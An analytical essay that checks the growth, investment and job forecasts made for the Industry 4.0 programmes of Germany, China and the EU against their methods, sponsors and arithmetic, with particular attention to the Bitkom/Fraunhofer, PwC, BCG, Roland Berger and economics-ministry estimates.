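# What government Industry 4.0 programmes predicted and what actually happened

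## The programmes in Germany, China and the EU, and how to score their forecasts

Industry 4.0 is the idea of factories whose machines, products and IT systems exchange data and partly control themselves. The name comes from Germany, where three advisers and officials settled on it at the end of 2010 and launched it at the Hannover trade fair in April 2011. The German government then built a programme around it, called Industrie 4.0. China followed in 2015 with Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan, and the European Commission in 2016 with its Digitising European Industry initiative. These programmes came with figures for growth, jobs and the spread of the technology, mostly for 2020 or 2025. Both years have passed, so the figures can now be checked. How to check a figure depends on what it measured, what kind of statement it was and who made it.

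### Four revolutions and a smart factory

The "4.0" refers to a fourth industrial revolution. *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, 2013), written for the German government, describes all four. The first began at the end of the 18th century, when water and steam power mechanised manufacturing. The second began around the turn of the 20th century with electrically powered mass production and its division of labour. The third began in the early 1970s, when electronics and IT automated factories further, helped by the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs a machine. The fourth is networked production, which the report's chart dates "today".

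The scheme is more a communication device than economic history. Its milestone for the second revolution, a production line in the Cincinnati slaughterhouses, dates from 1870, about thirty years before the revolution it illustrates. Kagermann and colleagues acknowledged that people at EU level and in the English-speaking world usually called the same trend the third industrial revolution. Some counted mass production as part of the first revolution, and some did not count automation as a separate revolution.

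The name "Industry 4.0" contained a prediction. The first three revolutions, based on steam, electricity and electronics, had already changed factories when the name was coined, but the fourth had yet to happen. The founding article, published in the engineering weekly VDI nachrichten (2011) two days before the Hannover fair opened, predicted that the Internet of Things would take over from the third revolution within the next decade, but gave no measure for judging whether it had.

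The prediction is based on the cyber-physical system, a physical object with a built-in computer, sensors that measure its surroundings, actuators such as motors and valves that act on those surroundings, and a network connection to other such objects and to the internet. Built-in computers had run machines for decades, but connecting them in this way was new. Sensor readings pass from the machine up through production control to the company's planning software ("vertical integration"), and data also pass between suppliers, manufacturers and customers ("horizontal integration"). A factory built on such systems is called a smart factory. In the most ambitious version, the unfinished workpiece carries a digital record of what it should become. Each station reads the record and processes the piece accordingly, with no central computer directing the sequence, so a factory could make a single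 item at a profit.

The worked examples were more modest. One, from Siemens, concerns a car-body assembly line with laser welding. The line ran three shifts a day, five days a week, and stayed on all weekend so it could restart immediately. Breaks in production accounted for 12 percent of its energy use, nearly all of it for robots, air extractors, and lasers and their cooling systems. Under the proposal, networked controls would switch the robots off even in short breaks and put them on standby in longer ones, and the extractor motors would run only as fast as the work required. Weekly consumption would drop from 45,000 kilowatt-hours to about 40,000.

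Kagermann and colleagues cautioned that refitting existing lines in this way was financially unattractive, so the saving would come with new machines. If that holds widely, factories will get the benefits of Industry 4.0 only as fast as they replace their equipment, and ten years is a short time for that.

### Germany: sell the equipment and use it

The German programme started in the Industry-Science Research Alliance, which advised the federal government on its High-Tech Strategy. Its members included Henning Kagermann, president of the engineering academy acatech and until 2009 head of the software company SAP, and Wolfgang Wahlster, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Wahlster recalled in a DFKI interview, *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), that "cyber-physical production systems" seemed too unwieldy as a project name. He suggested "Industrie 4.0"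 instead, partly because it resembled a software version number. He presented the name to Chancellor Angela Merkel and about 3,000 executives at the opening of the Hannover trade fair, and Merkel used it in her own speech.

In November 2011 the German government adopted Industrie 4.0 as a project of its High-Tech Strategy. A working group under Kagermann and Siegfried Dais of Bosch delivered provisional recommendations in October 2012 and gave Merkel its final report in Hannover on 8 April 2013. According to acatech's *Industrie 4.0* chronology, the industry associations Bitkom (digital industry), VDMA (machinery makers) and ZVEI (electrical manufacturers) founded the Plattform Industrie 4.0 the next day to coordinate the work. The government took a more visible part from 2015, when it planned to present a joint strategy with the associations, according to zi-online's trade-fair preview,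 *The Revolution starts in Hanover*.

Public money went into research and demonstration. The main funders were the research ministry (BMBF), the economics ministry (later BMWK) and the German Research Foundation (DFG). The Platform's research council, the Forschungsbeirat der Plattform Industrie 4.0, later analysed their projects. BMBF's guidelines of June 2014, *Richtlinien zur Förderung im Themenfeld Industrie 4.0*, offered support for bringing research onto the shop floor. The economics ministry points small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, defined by the EU as companies with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets) to testbeds at universities and institutes where they can try out networked production. The working group expected industry to do most of the implementation.

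The German strategy aimed to make the country's equipment makers the world's leading supplier of the new technology and its factories the leading market for it. One goal can be met without the other. A machine builder in Stuttgart may do well exporting smart equipment to Asia while nearby factories keep their old lines, in which case the productivity gain appears in another country's statistics. Export figures are evidence about the first goal, while adoption and productivity figures are evidence about the second.

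### China: upgrade and depend less on others

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Made in China 2025 in May 2015, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the work on it. The plan covered ten industries, from information technology and aviation to rail, medical equipment and farm machinery, with the digital upgrading of factories as one strand among several. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, describe its aims as less reliance on foreign technology, more innovation at home and companies that could compete worldwide. A separate technical roadmap attached numerical targets for market shares and self-sufficiency. (The three work for the research firm Rhodium Group and wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby with members operating in China.)

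China's tax benefits for innovation grew by an average of 28.8 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, and investment through government guidance funds, which channel state money into favoured industries, rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. These figures cover Chinese industrial policy in general, not just the plan. Foreign companies also came under pressure to produce in China if they wanted to keep selling there. By 2018, after the United States and others objected, Beijing had played down the plan's name, but Boullenois and colleagues found that the policies continued under other headings.

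The German and Chinese aims partly conflicted, because every smart machine that a German company exports to China counts towards Germany's ambition to be the leading supplier but against China's ambition to need fewer foreign machines.

### The EU: spread the technology

Digitising European Industry, launched in April 2016, was a much lighter instrument. The EU may only support its member states' industrial policies, so the Commission issued a communication, a policy paper without legal force. According to the European Court of Auditors (ECA) report *Digitising European Industry* (2020), the programme aimed to strengthen the EU's position in digital technologies and ensure that companies of every size, sector and region could benefit from them. The Commission's department for communications networks, DG CNECT, ran the programme.

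The Commission hoped to mobilise up to €50 billion of public and private investment over five years. It committed €500 million from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, to Digital Innovation Hubs, where companies can get advice, test technology and find partners. It committed €5 billion from the same programme to public-private partnerships, digital platforms and fields such as robotics and AI. The ECA found that the Commission had stated no intended outcomes and set no indicators or targets for them. The €50 billion figure covered only investment, so the Commission could in principle have raised it all without changing how factories worked.

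### Value added, productivity and the baseline

Many of the growth figures measure gross value added, the value of what a sector produces minus the cost of the inputs it buys. A machine builder that sells €100 million worth of machines and buys €60 million of steel, parts and services has a gross value added of €40 million. If that figure rises to €42 million a year later and prices have risen by 5 percent, real gross value added is unchanged.

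Labour productivity is real gross value added divided by either hours worked or persons employed. In a slump, companies often cut hours and keep their staff. Output per person then falls even if output per hour stays the same, so a comparison has to use the same measure throughout.

Sales are a poor substitute for value added because they include the cost of components bought from other companies. Kagermann and colleagues put German machinery makers' 2011 sales at €200.5 billion and their workforce at 931,000, which comes to about €215,000 in sales per employee.

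The baseline is what would have happened without the technology or the programme. It has to be estimated because no statistical office records it, and for Industry 4.0 the starting point was well above zero. The working group estimated that IT already supported about 90 percent of industrial manufacturing processes. In a January 2013 survey by the three associations, mainly of machinery makers, 33 of 278 companies said they were already putting Industrie 4.0 into practice. Some of the later networking would have happened anyway, so a forecaster who credits all of it to Industry 4.0 overstates the effect.

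### Forecast, potential estimate and target

A forecast is a statement of what will happen by a given date. A potential estimate is a statement of what could be gained if the technology were widely used, without any claim that it will be. A target is a number that a government says it will try to reach by a given date.

In a hypothetical example, a programme forecasts that a technology will add €10 billion to one industry's real gross value added between 2015 and 2025. Value added grows from €100 billion to €112 billion over the decade, and companies producing 40 percent of the industry's output adopt the technology. A careful study estimates that value added would have reached €108 billion in 2025 without the technology, so the technology added €4 billion.

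- "Networked production will add €10 billion by 2025" is a forecast, and it was too high by €6 billion.
- "Networked production could add €10 billion if every company adopted it" is a potential estimate, and it survives. Two fifths of the industry adopted the technology and produced two fifths of the gain. (This assumes that the other companies would have gained as much, which is doubtful if those with most to gain moved first.)
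- "We aim to raise the industry's value added by €10 billion by 2025" is a target, and the government beat it by €2 billion. It deserves little credit, because €8 billion would have come anyway.

The potential estimate is the hardest of these to refute. Unless it specifies how many companies must adopt the technology, its publisher can blame any shortfall on slow adoption. Readers can also take it for a forecast. Bitkom (2015) wrote that Industrie 4.0 had the "potential" to create €78 billion of additional gross value added by 2025, but labelled the accompanying chart "Prognose", the German for forecast. The fair way to score such a number is as both a potential estimate and a forecast, stating which reading the verdict depends on.

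Targets are hard to score when nobody specifies how to measure them. The project's original title, from January 2011, included the goal of making Germany the lead provider of cyber-physical systems by 2020, and Plattform Industrie 4.0 (2014) repeated the goal for production systems. In 2021, Wahlster, who had helped set the goal, told DFKI that Germany had achieved it. His reasons were that German suppliers were a year or two ahead and that every smart factory in the world used their components, neither of which is a measure of market share.

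The working group's own figures show that whether Germany had met the goal depends on the measure. In 2013 the group described Germany as the world's largest exporter of automation products, with €29 billion against China's €27 billion, but China had 30 percent of world production and Germany only 10 percent. Germany had therefore reached the goal seven years early if measured by exports, but was far from it if measured by production. Neither figure is conclusive, because automation products are a broader and older category than cyber-physical systems, but the goal came with no better measure.

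### Whose number it is

Governments set some of these numbers themselves, most clearly China's targets, the Commission's €50 billion and the German goal for 2020. Associations, consultancies and research institutes produced most of the growth estimates, which ministries commissioned or quoted. For example, the German economics ministry commissioned *Erschließen der Potenziale der Anwendung von ,Industrie 4.0‘ im Mittelstand* (Bischoff, Taphorn and colleagues, 2015), a study of Industrie 4.0's potential for SMEs, and a consultancy, a Fraunhofer institute and a regional innovation agency wrote it. A ministry has to answer for a target it set, but it can give someone else's estimate authority by quoting it without committing to the number.

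Interests differ too. The associations behind the Platform represent companies that sell the equipment and software. Bitkom, VDMA and ZVEI's *Zukunftsstrategie* (2013), published the month the Platform was founded, called the internet the steam engine of the 21st century, which is as much a sales pitch as an assessment. The ministries kept a formal distance, and the working group's provisional report, *Umsetzungsempfehlungen für das Zukunftsprojekt Industrie 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, 2012), lists their officials only as guests. One guest, Wolf-Dieter Lukas, headed the research ministry's department for key technologies and had co-written the founding article with Kagermann and Wahlster. In Germany, at least, it is hard to separate what the government predicted from what industry told it, because some people had a part in both.

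Figures also lose details when later reports cite them. The ECA, which had no commercial interest in promoting the technology, cited studies according to which digitalisation "will add" more than €110 billion a year to the revenue of European industry. The sentence is worded as a forecast but gives no year by which the gain should arrive, and the figure refers to revenue rather than value added.

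## Growth forecasts built on expert interviews and company surveys

The €78 billion that Bitkom presented as a forecast in 2015 came from a study it had commissioned the year before. Bauer, Schlund and colleagues (2014) wrote the study, *Industrie 4.0 – Volkswirtschaftliches Potenzial für Deutschland* ("economic potential for Germany"), at the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (IAO) in Stuttgart. Within about a year, the consultancies PwC, Roland Berger and BCG had published larger figures, and the economics ministry had published a comparison of several estimates. Germany had too few networked factories at the time for anyone to measure their effect on a whole industry, so the forecasters mostly asked people in industry what they expected, then scaled the answers up to a sector, a country or a continent.

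### From a percentage to €78.77 billion

To define what they were estimating, Bauer and colleagues examined 104 descriptions and definitions of Industrie 4.0. They found that these varied widely and settled on five fields of technology: embedded systems, the smart factory, robust networks, cloud computing and IT security. They then looked for places where networking could help in a typical company's activities, from incoming goods to customer service. Managers with experience of early projects helped them estimate a percentage gain for each of six sectors, which they multiplied by the sector's gross value added in 2013. For machinery makers, an expected gain of 30 percent by 2025 on €76.79 billion came to €23.04 billion.

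| Sector | Value added 2013 (€ billion) | Expected gain by 2025 | Gain per year | Value added 2025 (€ billion) | Gain (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 40.08 | 30% | 2.21% | 52.10 | 12.02 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 74.00 | 20% | 1.53% | 88.80 | 14.80 |
| Machinery and plant | 76.79 | 30% | 2.21% | 99.83 | 23.04 |
| Electrical equipment | 40.27 | 30% | 2.21% | 52.35 | 12.08 |
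| Agriculture and forestry | 18.55 | 15% | 1.17% | 21.33 | 2.78 |
| Information and communications technology | 93.65 | 15% | 1.17% | 107.70 | 14.05 |
| **Six sectors** | **343.34** | **23%** | **1.74%** | **422.11** | **78.77** |
| Whole economy (extrapolated) | 2,326.61 | 11.5% | 1.27% | 2,593.06 | 267.45 |

The yearly rates compound, so 2.21 percent a year for twelve years comes to 30 percent. The €78.77 billion is therefore the extra value added in 2025 alone. If the gain built up steadily, the extra value added over all twelve years would total roughly €500 billion. The difference between annual and cumulative figures matters when comparing this study with later ones, because some consultancies published ten-year totals.

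According to a footnote, the 2025 column leaves out general economic growth and compares only a Germany with Industrie 4.0 and a Germany without it. The €99.83 billion for machinery therefore does not predict what machinery makers would produce in 2025. Strong export demand could have raised their output above that figure without any networking, and a recession could have kept it lower even if the technology had worked as hoped. The study also made no separate adjustment for inflation, on the grounds that process improvements and better products would have their effect whatever happened to prices. The 2013 column is also partly an estimate, because the study took sector figures for 2010 and raised them all, from farming to carmaking, by Germany's overall growth in 2011 and 2012.

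The multiplication also assumes that value added rises as fast as productivity, because Bauer and colleagues described the 30 percent as a rise in productivity but applied it to value added. That assumption holds only if companies keep everyone at work and sell the extra output without cutting prices. A machinery maker whose productivity rises by 30 percent could instead make the same products with 23 percent fewer working hours, and its value added would hardly change. Some of the expected gain was to come from new products and services, where this problem is smaller, but the study gives one percentage per sector without separating that part of the gain from the rest.

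### Nine managers, three of them from the sponsors

Deutsche Telekom, Infineon and SAP paid for the study. They sell networks, chips and business software, which smart factories need. The authors thanked nine interviewees by name. Three worked for the sponsors, two for the machine-tool maker Trumpf, and one each for Bosch, Daimler, the farm-machinery maker Claas and a chemical works in Bad Köstritz.

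This left very little evidence for some sectors. Agriculture was represented by a company that sells harvesters, and the only chemicals manager among the nine was Volker Damrath of the Bad Köstritz works. He wanted live data on his suppliers' reliability so that he could hold less stock, and a quick way to put incoming orders into the most efficient sequence. Both would be useful, but it is hard to see how they support a forecast of 30 percent for the whole chemical industry rather than 10.

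Two of the percentages match numbers that were already in circulation. Hagen Rickmann of Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems reported that a joint trial with Claas had made production at least about 15 percent more efficient, and the figure for agriculture is also 15 percent. The government's working group had expected gains of up to 30 percent, the same as the figure for chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment. People who have to guess tend to choose a number they have heard, but neither match proves that anyone copied one.

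The choice of interviewees also pushed the estimates up. Bauer and colleagues picked sectors that were working intensively on Industrie 4.0 and managers who had led pilot projects. These managers knew the technology best, but they had less reason to know about companies that had tried it and given up, or had never seen a reason to try it. Heinz-Jürgen Prokop of Trumpf took a more sober view than the percentages suggest. He considered Industrie 4.0 an evolution and said that Trumpf's existing production systems already had many of its features. To that extent, part of the expected gain should have been counted in the baseline.

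The authors acknowledged that nobody could yet predict the benefits of widespread use or the sectors it would affect most, and that it was completely open how long the technology would take to spread. Yet their percentages are forecasts for 2025 that assume widespread use. The calculation includes nothing to support that timing, such as an estimate of how many companies would have adopted the technology by then.

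They defended the figure as a cautious estimate of potential. They considered the experts' statements realistic to conservative, because many applications and business models were still unknown and because the study left out fields such as smart homes and healthcare. That is a fair argument for a higher number, but unknown obstacles, which they did not weigh, are an equally good argument for a lower one. The study's contributors also disagreed about whether the true figure was likely to be higher or lower. Bitkom's president, Dieter Kempf, promised "at least" €78 billion in the foreword, while the final chapter gives "up to" €78 billion.

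Interviews like these are good evidence of what improvements informed people hoped for in 2014 and where in the factory they hoped to find them. A production manager can judge how much scrap or waiting time a networked line would save. But the €78.77 billion forecast depends on how soon thousands of other companies will replace their machines, what competitors will charge, and how far the industry would have got anyway, and a production manager has no special knowledge of these.

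### The extrapolation to the whole economy

The six sectors produced about 15 percent of German value added. To estimate the total roughly, Bauer and colleagues assumed that the other sectors would gain at half the rate of these six. They published a figure of €267.45 billion by 2025, which does not follow from that assumption.

According to the footnote, the total is the six sectors' €78.77 billion plus the gain in all other sectors at half the rate. Those other sectors had a value added of €1,983 billion, so half of 23 percent, or about 11.5 percent, would add some €228 billion and bring the total to about €306 billion. The printed €267.45 billion results only if the half rate is applied to the entire economy, which also halves the gain of the six sectors. This calculation fits the loose wording of the main text but contradicts the footnote. The columns are also inconsistent, since value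 added in the bottom row rises by €266.45 billion, not €267.45 billion.

The yearly rate is wrong under either reading. A gain of 11.5 percent over twelve years is about 0.9 percent a year, but the table lists 1.27 percent, which would add up to 16 percent, or some €380 billion.

This does not affect the €78.77 billion figure, which is at least arithmetically correct, but it does show how little support the larger figure had. The remaining 85 percent of the economy includes hospitals, schools and estate agents, yet the authors supported the half rate with only a few examples from mining, construction and retail, though they did call the calculation rough.

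### PwC asks 235 companies

A few months later PwC had a much larger sample. For *Industrie 4.0 – Chancen und Herausforderungen der vierten industriellen Revolution*, Geissbauer, Schrauf and colleagues (2014) had the polling company TNS Emnid question 235 German industrial companies in five sectors. On average, the companies planned to put 3.3 percent of their yearly revenue into Industrie 4.0 over the next five years. In return they expected to become 18 percent more efficient over the five years, to cut costs by 14 percent, and to gain an extra 2.5 percent of revenue a year. (They also expected to have digitised most of their operations by then.)

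PwC multiplied the investment percentages by each sector's total 2012 revenue and arrived at investment of €40 billion a year until 2020. The car industry accounted for the largest share, €11.2 billion. TNS Emnid had surveyed suppliers in that industry, and PwC applied their answers to the carmakers as well.

The €40 billion was also almost half of the companies' planned equipment purchases. A factory that replaces a worn-out milling machine in 2017 will get one with a network connection, because that is what manufacturers sell by then. If the whole price counts as investment in Industrie 4.0, much of the €40 billion is ordinary replacement spending. PwC's estimate of cost savings, 2.6 percent a year, is better because PwC described them as additional to the usual savings, which gives the estimate a baseline.

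Adding up companies' sales expectations can also overstate an industry's growth, however large the sample. Suppose that two pump makers each expect smarter pumps to raise their sales by 10 percent. If each expects to win those sales from the other, the industry's sales will not grow, even if both are well informed. PwC touched on a version of this problem when it pointed out that companies could reach the expected savings only if their suppliers also cut costs and passed the savings on. A supplier that passes savings on charges less, which lowers the revenue that companies in the survey expected to rise. Exports make the problem less serious, since German companies could all gain sales at the expense of foreign ones, but the survey figures do not show how much of the expected growth would come from foreign competitors.

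The most cautious passage in the PwC study was written by a guest contributor, Dieter Wegener, who coordinated Industrie 4.0 at Siemens, a company that stood to profit from the equipment sales. He wrote that the big additional advantages still had to be defined in each case. Many factories already ran highly optimised processes in a fixed sequence. Wegener expected these to keep improving and to slow the arrival of new ones, which is the baseline problem.

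### BCG's 1 percent

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published its figures in April 2015. According to the press release for its report, *Industry 4.0 Lifts Automation and Mass Customization to New Levels* (2015), German manufacturers would raise their productivity by €90 billion to €150 billion within five to ten years and gain about €30 billion a year in revenue, but would have to invest about €250 billion over ten years. BCG also expected additional jobs.

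The revenue figure can be read in two ways that differ by a factor of ten. BCG equated the €30 billion with roughly 1 percent of Germany's gross domestic product (GDP). In the headline, it described growth of about 1 percent of GDP as "possible in ten years", which suggests that Germany would be 1 percent richer in 2025 than it would otherwise have been. That is a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year, too little to detect in the national accounts. Further down, BCG wrote of "additional revenue growth of about EUR 30 billion a year". If revenue rises by a further €30 billion every year, it will be €300 billion higher after a decade, or about 10 percent of GDP. The headline makes the smaller figure more likely, but a hurried reader could easily think BCG was forecasting an extra percentage point of growth every year.

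Even the modest reading overstates the effect on GDP, which counts value added rather than revenue. By German statisticians' rule of thumb, revenue is about 3.5 times value added, so €30 billion of revenue contains less than €9 billion of value added, or 0.3 percent of GDP.

BCG also gave no period for the productivity gain of €90 billion to €150 billion, but it must be a yearly saving, reached after five to ten years. BCG put the gain at 5 to 8 percent of manufacturers' total costs, which implies costs of about €1.8 trillion, the size of one year's costs. If the gain were a total for the decade, companies would be spending €250 billion to save at most €150 billion.

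BCG's press release was firmer about growth than most of the report was. In the report, Rüßmann, Lorenz and colleagues offered the German benefits as an illustration of Industry 4.0's "potential impact" on manufacturing worldwide, though they wrote more definitely that the changes "will generate" €25 billion to €38 billion in the car industry. The press release used the word "predict" for the report's claims about growth, which turned a potential estimate into a forecast, in the terms set out earlier.

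### Roland Berger's gain and loss

Roland Berger's *The Digital Transformation of Industry*, which the Federation of German Industries (BDI) commissioned, made the largest headline forecast. Published in early 2015, it estimated that European industry could add €1.25 trillion of value by 2025, or lose €605 billion if it missed the digital transformation. For Germany, it estimated a gain of €425 billion or a loss of €220 billion. The consultants held workshops, collected questionnaires from more than 300 decision-makers at German companies and interviewed 30 board members and technology chiefs. "Europe" meant the fifteen countries that had joined the EU before 2004, plus Norway and Turkey. This excluded Poland and the Czech Republic, which have many car plants.

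To calculate the loss, the consultants first estimated how much the share of information and communications technology in each industry's value added would rise by 2025. Their estimates were about 17 percentage points for cars and logistics and 5 for chemicals and aerospace. They then assumed that foreign competitors would capture the entire increase. They based this assumption on Nokia, which had led the mobile phone market and lost it to Apple and others within a few years. The scenario is legitimate as a warning, but for it to hold as a forecast, European companies would have to win none of a fast-growing business in their own industries.

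Much of the difference between the €1.25 trillion headline and Bitkom's €78.77 billion comes from how the gains are counted. Captions in the study give yearly gains for six of its eight industries, and these add up to €239 billion. A yearly gain that rises in a straight line from zero in 2015 to €250 billion in 2025 adds up to exactly €1.25 trillion over the decade, so the headline is very probably a ten-year total. On the same basis, Germany's €425 billion becomes about €85 billion in 2025, which is close to the Bitkom figure. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Roland Berger included logistics, left out farming, and counted changes well beyond the factory, such as self-driving cars. Still, the two German forecasts may well describe yearly gains of the same size.

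These two figures are also nearly impossible to refute, because almost any possible outcome for European industry by 2025 lies between a loss of €605 billion and a gain of €1.25 trillion.

The consultancies' estimates of how much investment the transformation would require differed by a factor of eleven. Roland Berger estimated that Germany's core industries would need to invest €35 billion up to 2025, or €3.5 billion a year. BCG's figure works out at €25 billion a year and PwC's at €40 billion. The three covered different industries, but that cannot explain so large a gap. They probably disagreed about which purchases to count as investment in Industry 4.0, in which case their estimates of the return on it are not comparable either.

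### How the ministry's study reached €153.5 billion

In March 2015 the economics ministry published a literature review, *Industrie 4.0 – Volks- und betriebswirtschaftliche Faktoren für den Standort Deutschland*. Wischmann, Wangler and Botthof (2015), of the institute iit in Berlin, looked through about 65 publications and evaluated 29 of them. They reported in the summary that specific estimates put Germany's growth potential at about €153.5 billion over the next five years. Readers would naturally take this figure for the combined result of many studies.

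But the table behind it lists four estimates side by side as yearly amounts, without adding or averaging them. The estimates come from the Bitkom and PwC studies, a 2013 McKinsey study on the worldwide effects of new technologies, and a 2014 Roland Berger study on Europe's investment needs. Three of the four needed converting before they could be compared.

| Estimate | Starting figure | Conversion | Result for Germany (€ billion a year) | Verdict of Wischmann and colleagues |
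|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2013 | €29 trillion worldwide by 2025 from the Internet of Things | Spread over about ten years; German share of 5% | 145 | Very rough and optimistic |
| Roland Berger, 2014 | €90 billion of investment needed each year in Europe | German share of 20%, or €18 billion; assumption that it pays off | At least 20 | Conservative |
| Bitkom and Fraunhofer IAO, 2014 | €78.77 billion of value added by 2025 | Multiplied by 3.5 to get revenue; divided by ten | 28 | Optimistic |
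| PwC, 2014 | Extra revenue of 2.5% a year | None | 30 | Optimistic |

Three of the results lie between €20 billion and €30 billion, but much of this agreement comes from how the figures were converted. The Roland Berger figure was originally a cost, which Wischmann and colleagues turned into a benefit by assuming that companies would earn back slightly more than they spent. They divided the Bitkom figure by ten, although it covers twelve years, and dividing by twelve would have given €23 billion. The factor of 3.5 is an average that fits few sectors well. In the Fraunhofer study's own data for 2010, revenue was about 2.4 times value added in machinery and 4.5 times in the car industry.

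The survey covered 29 studies, but its headline figure of €153.5 billion is based on only one, PwC's poll of 235 companies. The figure is five times €30.7 billion, PwC's unrounded figure for extra revenue in one year. Wischmann and colleagues did not show this multiplication, but they wrote that PwC's estimate implied an increase of about €150 billion by 2020. They preferred PwC's study to Bitkom's because it had a larger sample and a shorter horizon.

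The €153.5 billion could be the sum of €30.7 billion in extra revenue in each of five years. PwC, however, described a growth rate. If revenue rises by a further €30.7 billion every year, €153.5 billion is the extra revenue in the fifth year alone, and the five-year total is €460 billion. Under both readings, the figure measures revenue and is not an amount gained every year. Dividing it by the authors' factor of 3.5 gives about €44 billion of value added.

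The authors listed most of the objections a dozen pages after the headline figure. They wrote that the estimates were rough and relied largely on expert opinion, and that the decimal places suggested a precision the methods could hardly justify. It was unclear whether anyone had discounted future gains to present values, and the calculations did not generally use a model of the whole economy, in which workers and capital that move into one industry have to leave another. They particularly criticised the Bitkom study for relying on eight experts. The Bitkom study profiles eight experts but thanks nine. They concluded that the figures were little more than a rough guide. The ministry, which issued the brochure as part of its public relations work, put the €153.5 billion on the first page of the summary.

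### Companies that expected costs to exceed revenue

Wischmann and colleagues also pointed out a gap in the PwC survey that PwC had not discussed. Companies planned to invest 3.3 percent of their revenue each year but expected only 2.5 percent in additional revenue, or €40 billion against €30.7 billion. They concluded that, from the companies' point of view, no sector currently had an incentive to invest in Industrie 4.0. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PwC because it omits the expected cost savings and covers only five years, when most industrial investments have at least ten to pay off. But it also overstates the return, because companies pay for investments out of profit, which is only a fraction of revenue.

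They then ran their own survey of 53 industry experts, about half of them from SMEs. They found the participants mainly through mailing lists connected with the ministry's own Industrie 4.0 research programme, and warned that this would distort the results in favour of the technology. Even these respondents expected costs to exceed additional revenue for the first five years and the two to draw level after about six. The authors were encouraged by this, reasoning that companies invest as soon as the discounted returns look positive, so extensive investment could begin within one to three years, between 2016 and 2018. This forecast was based on the respondents' impressions of their own future revenue.

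Wischmann and colleagues used network effects to explain why the forecast gain for the country was so large when the companies that were supposed to produce it expected so little. A common standard becomes more useful to each company as others adopt it. Their example has two large manufacturers and three smaller suppliers. At first, each supplier can exchange data only with its customers. Connecting costs a supplier 1.2 units and brings it 1, so it stays out, although for all five companies together the benefit of 8 units would exceed the cost of 7.8. Once everyone has connected, the suppliers can also work with one another, and the total benefit rises to 10 at the same cost. If both manufacturers agree on a single standard, the benefit rises further and the cost falls.

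This is the best argument in any of these studies for why a survey might underestimate the gain. Each company reports what it would gain by connecting alone, so adding up the answers misses what companies would gain by connecting together. The argument also gives governments a reason to help bring about common standards. But the numbers were chosen so that the suppliers would lose and the economy would gain, as the paper openly states. The idea was tested by asking the same 53 people whether they expected Industrie 4.0 to bring them new business partners, and most of the evidence drawn from their answers was that small companies hoped for the most new partners.

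## Job forecasts built on labour-market models

A factory that becomes more productive can either sell more or employ fewer people. The growth studies mostly left open which would happen, but anyone forecasting employment had to decide. Estimates available to Germans in 2015 included a gain of 350,000 jobs from Industry 4.0, a loss of 60,000, and the possibility that machines could do 42 or even 59 percent of existing jobs. The researchers disagreed mainly about how much more companies would sell, and some left sales out altogether. They disagreed less about what machines could do than these figures suggest.

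### BCG's model and its revenue assumption

In April 2015 BCG predicted about 390,000 additional German jobs. In September it published a more detailed model, built with the market research firm IoT Analytics, in *Man and Machine in Industry 4.0* (Lorenz, Rüßmann et al., 2015). The consultants began with ten uses of the technology, such as predictive maintenance, self-driving vehicles inside the factory and robots that help with assembly. They divided the roughly 7 million workers in 23 industries into 40 job families, or groups of jobs with related skills. Twenty industry experts helped them judge how each use would change the number of people needed in each family. For example, a wind turbine maker that monitors its turbines remotely needs fewer traditional service technicians and more data specialists. The consultants then scaled up their estimates from individual workplaces to factories,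 industries and all of manufacturing.

In its base case, BCG assumed that the adoption rate would be 50 percent and that Industry 4.0 would raise manufacturers' revenue by an extra 1 percent a year. On these assumptions, about 610,000 jobs in assembly and production would disappear by 2025. Companies would need 210,000 more highly skilled people in IT, analytics and research, and the extra revenue would create another 760,000 jobs. BCG put the total gain at 960,000 (the parts add up to 970,000, presumably because of rounding) and the net gain at 350,000, or 5 percent of the workforce.

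Without the extra revenue, the same figures give a net loss of 400,000 jobs. BCG's press release, *Industry 4.0 Will Promote Job Growth* (2015), described the 960,000 new jobs as "particularly in IT and data science", but nearly four fifths of them, 760,000, depended on higher sales. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. Revenue that grows by an extra 1 percent a year is about 10.5 percent higher after ten years, and 10.5 percent of 7 million workers is about 730,000.

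Lorenz and colleagues also published results for other assumptions. The table gives the net change in German jobs between 2015 and 2025, in thousands.

| Adoption rate | Extra revenue growth of 0.5% a year | 1.0% a year | 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +130 | +530 | +950 |
| 50% | −40 | +350 | +760 |
| 70% | −180 | +200 | +600 |

Half a percentage point of revenue growth changes the forecast by about 400,000 jobs, more than the base case's entire net gain. At 50 percent adoption, the forecast becomes a net job loss if extra growth is below about 0.55 percent a year. Lorenz and colleagues gave reasons to expect more sales, such as customised products and manufacturers selling compressed air as a service instead of compressors, but they did not derive the 1 percent growth figure from these reasons.

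In the table, jobs fall as adoption rises because the model keeps revenue growth the same however many companies adopt the technology, although the technology is supposed to produce that growth. If growth rose with adoption, the plausible cases would be the three on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which all show job gains. To that extent, BCG's result is more robust than the middle row suggests, but it still depends on roughly the base case's ratio of revenue growth to adoption.

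That ratio is hard to reconcile with the smaller interpretation of BCG's April forecast, in which manufacturers' revenue would be €30 billion higher after ten years. BCG's April figures imply manufacturing costs of about €1.8 trillion a year, so 10.5 percent more revenue would be about €190 billion in 2025. An extra €30 billion would amount to growth of less than 0.2 percent a year. At that rate, a straight-line extrapolation from the middle row of the table gives a loss of around 300,000 jobs.

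In BCG's forecast, Lorenz and colleagues noted that automation and offshoring had cut Germany's manufacturing workforce by 18 percent between 1997 and 2013, even though production grew. They expected a different outcome this time, partly because they thought labour costs would matter less in automated factories and companies would bring jobs back from abroad.

In 2016 Lorenz, Küpper and colleagues, in *Time to Accelerate in the Race Toward Industry 4.0*, put the net gain at about 400,000 jobs. This was the September result with the 610,000 lost jobs rounded to 600,000 and the 960,000 new ones to 1 million, which added 50,000 to the net gain. BCG therefore made only two separate estimates. Lorenz and Rüßmann worked on both, so the similarity of the two estimates is weak confirmation.

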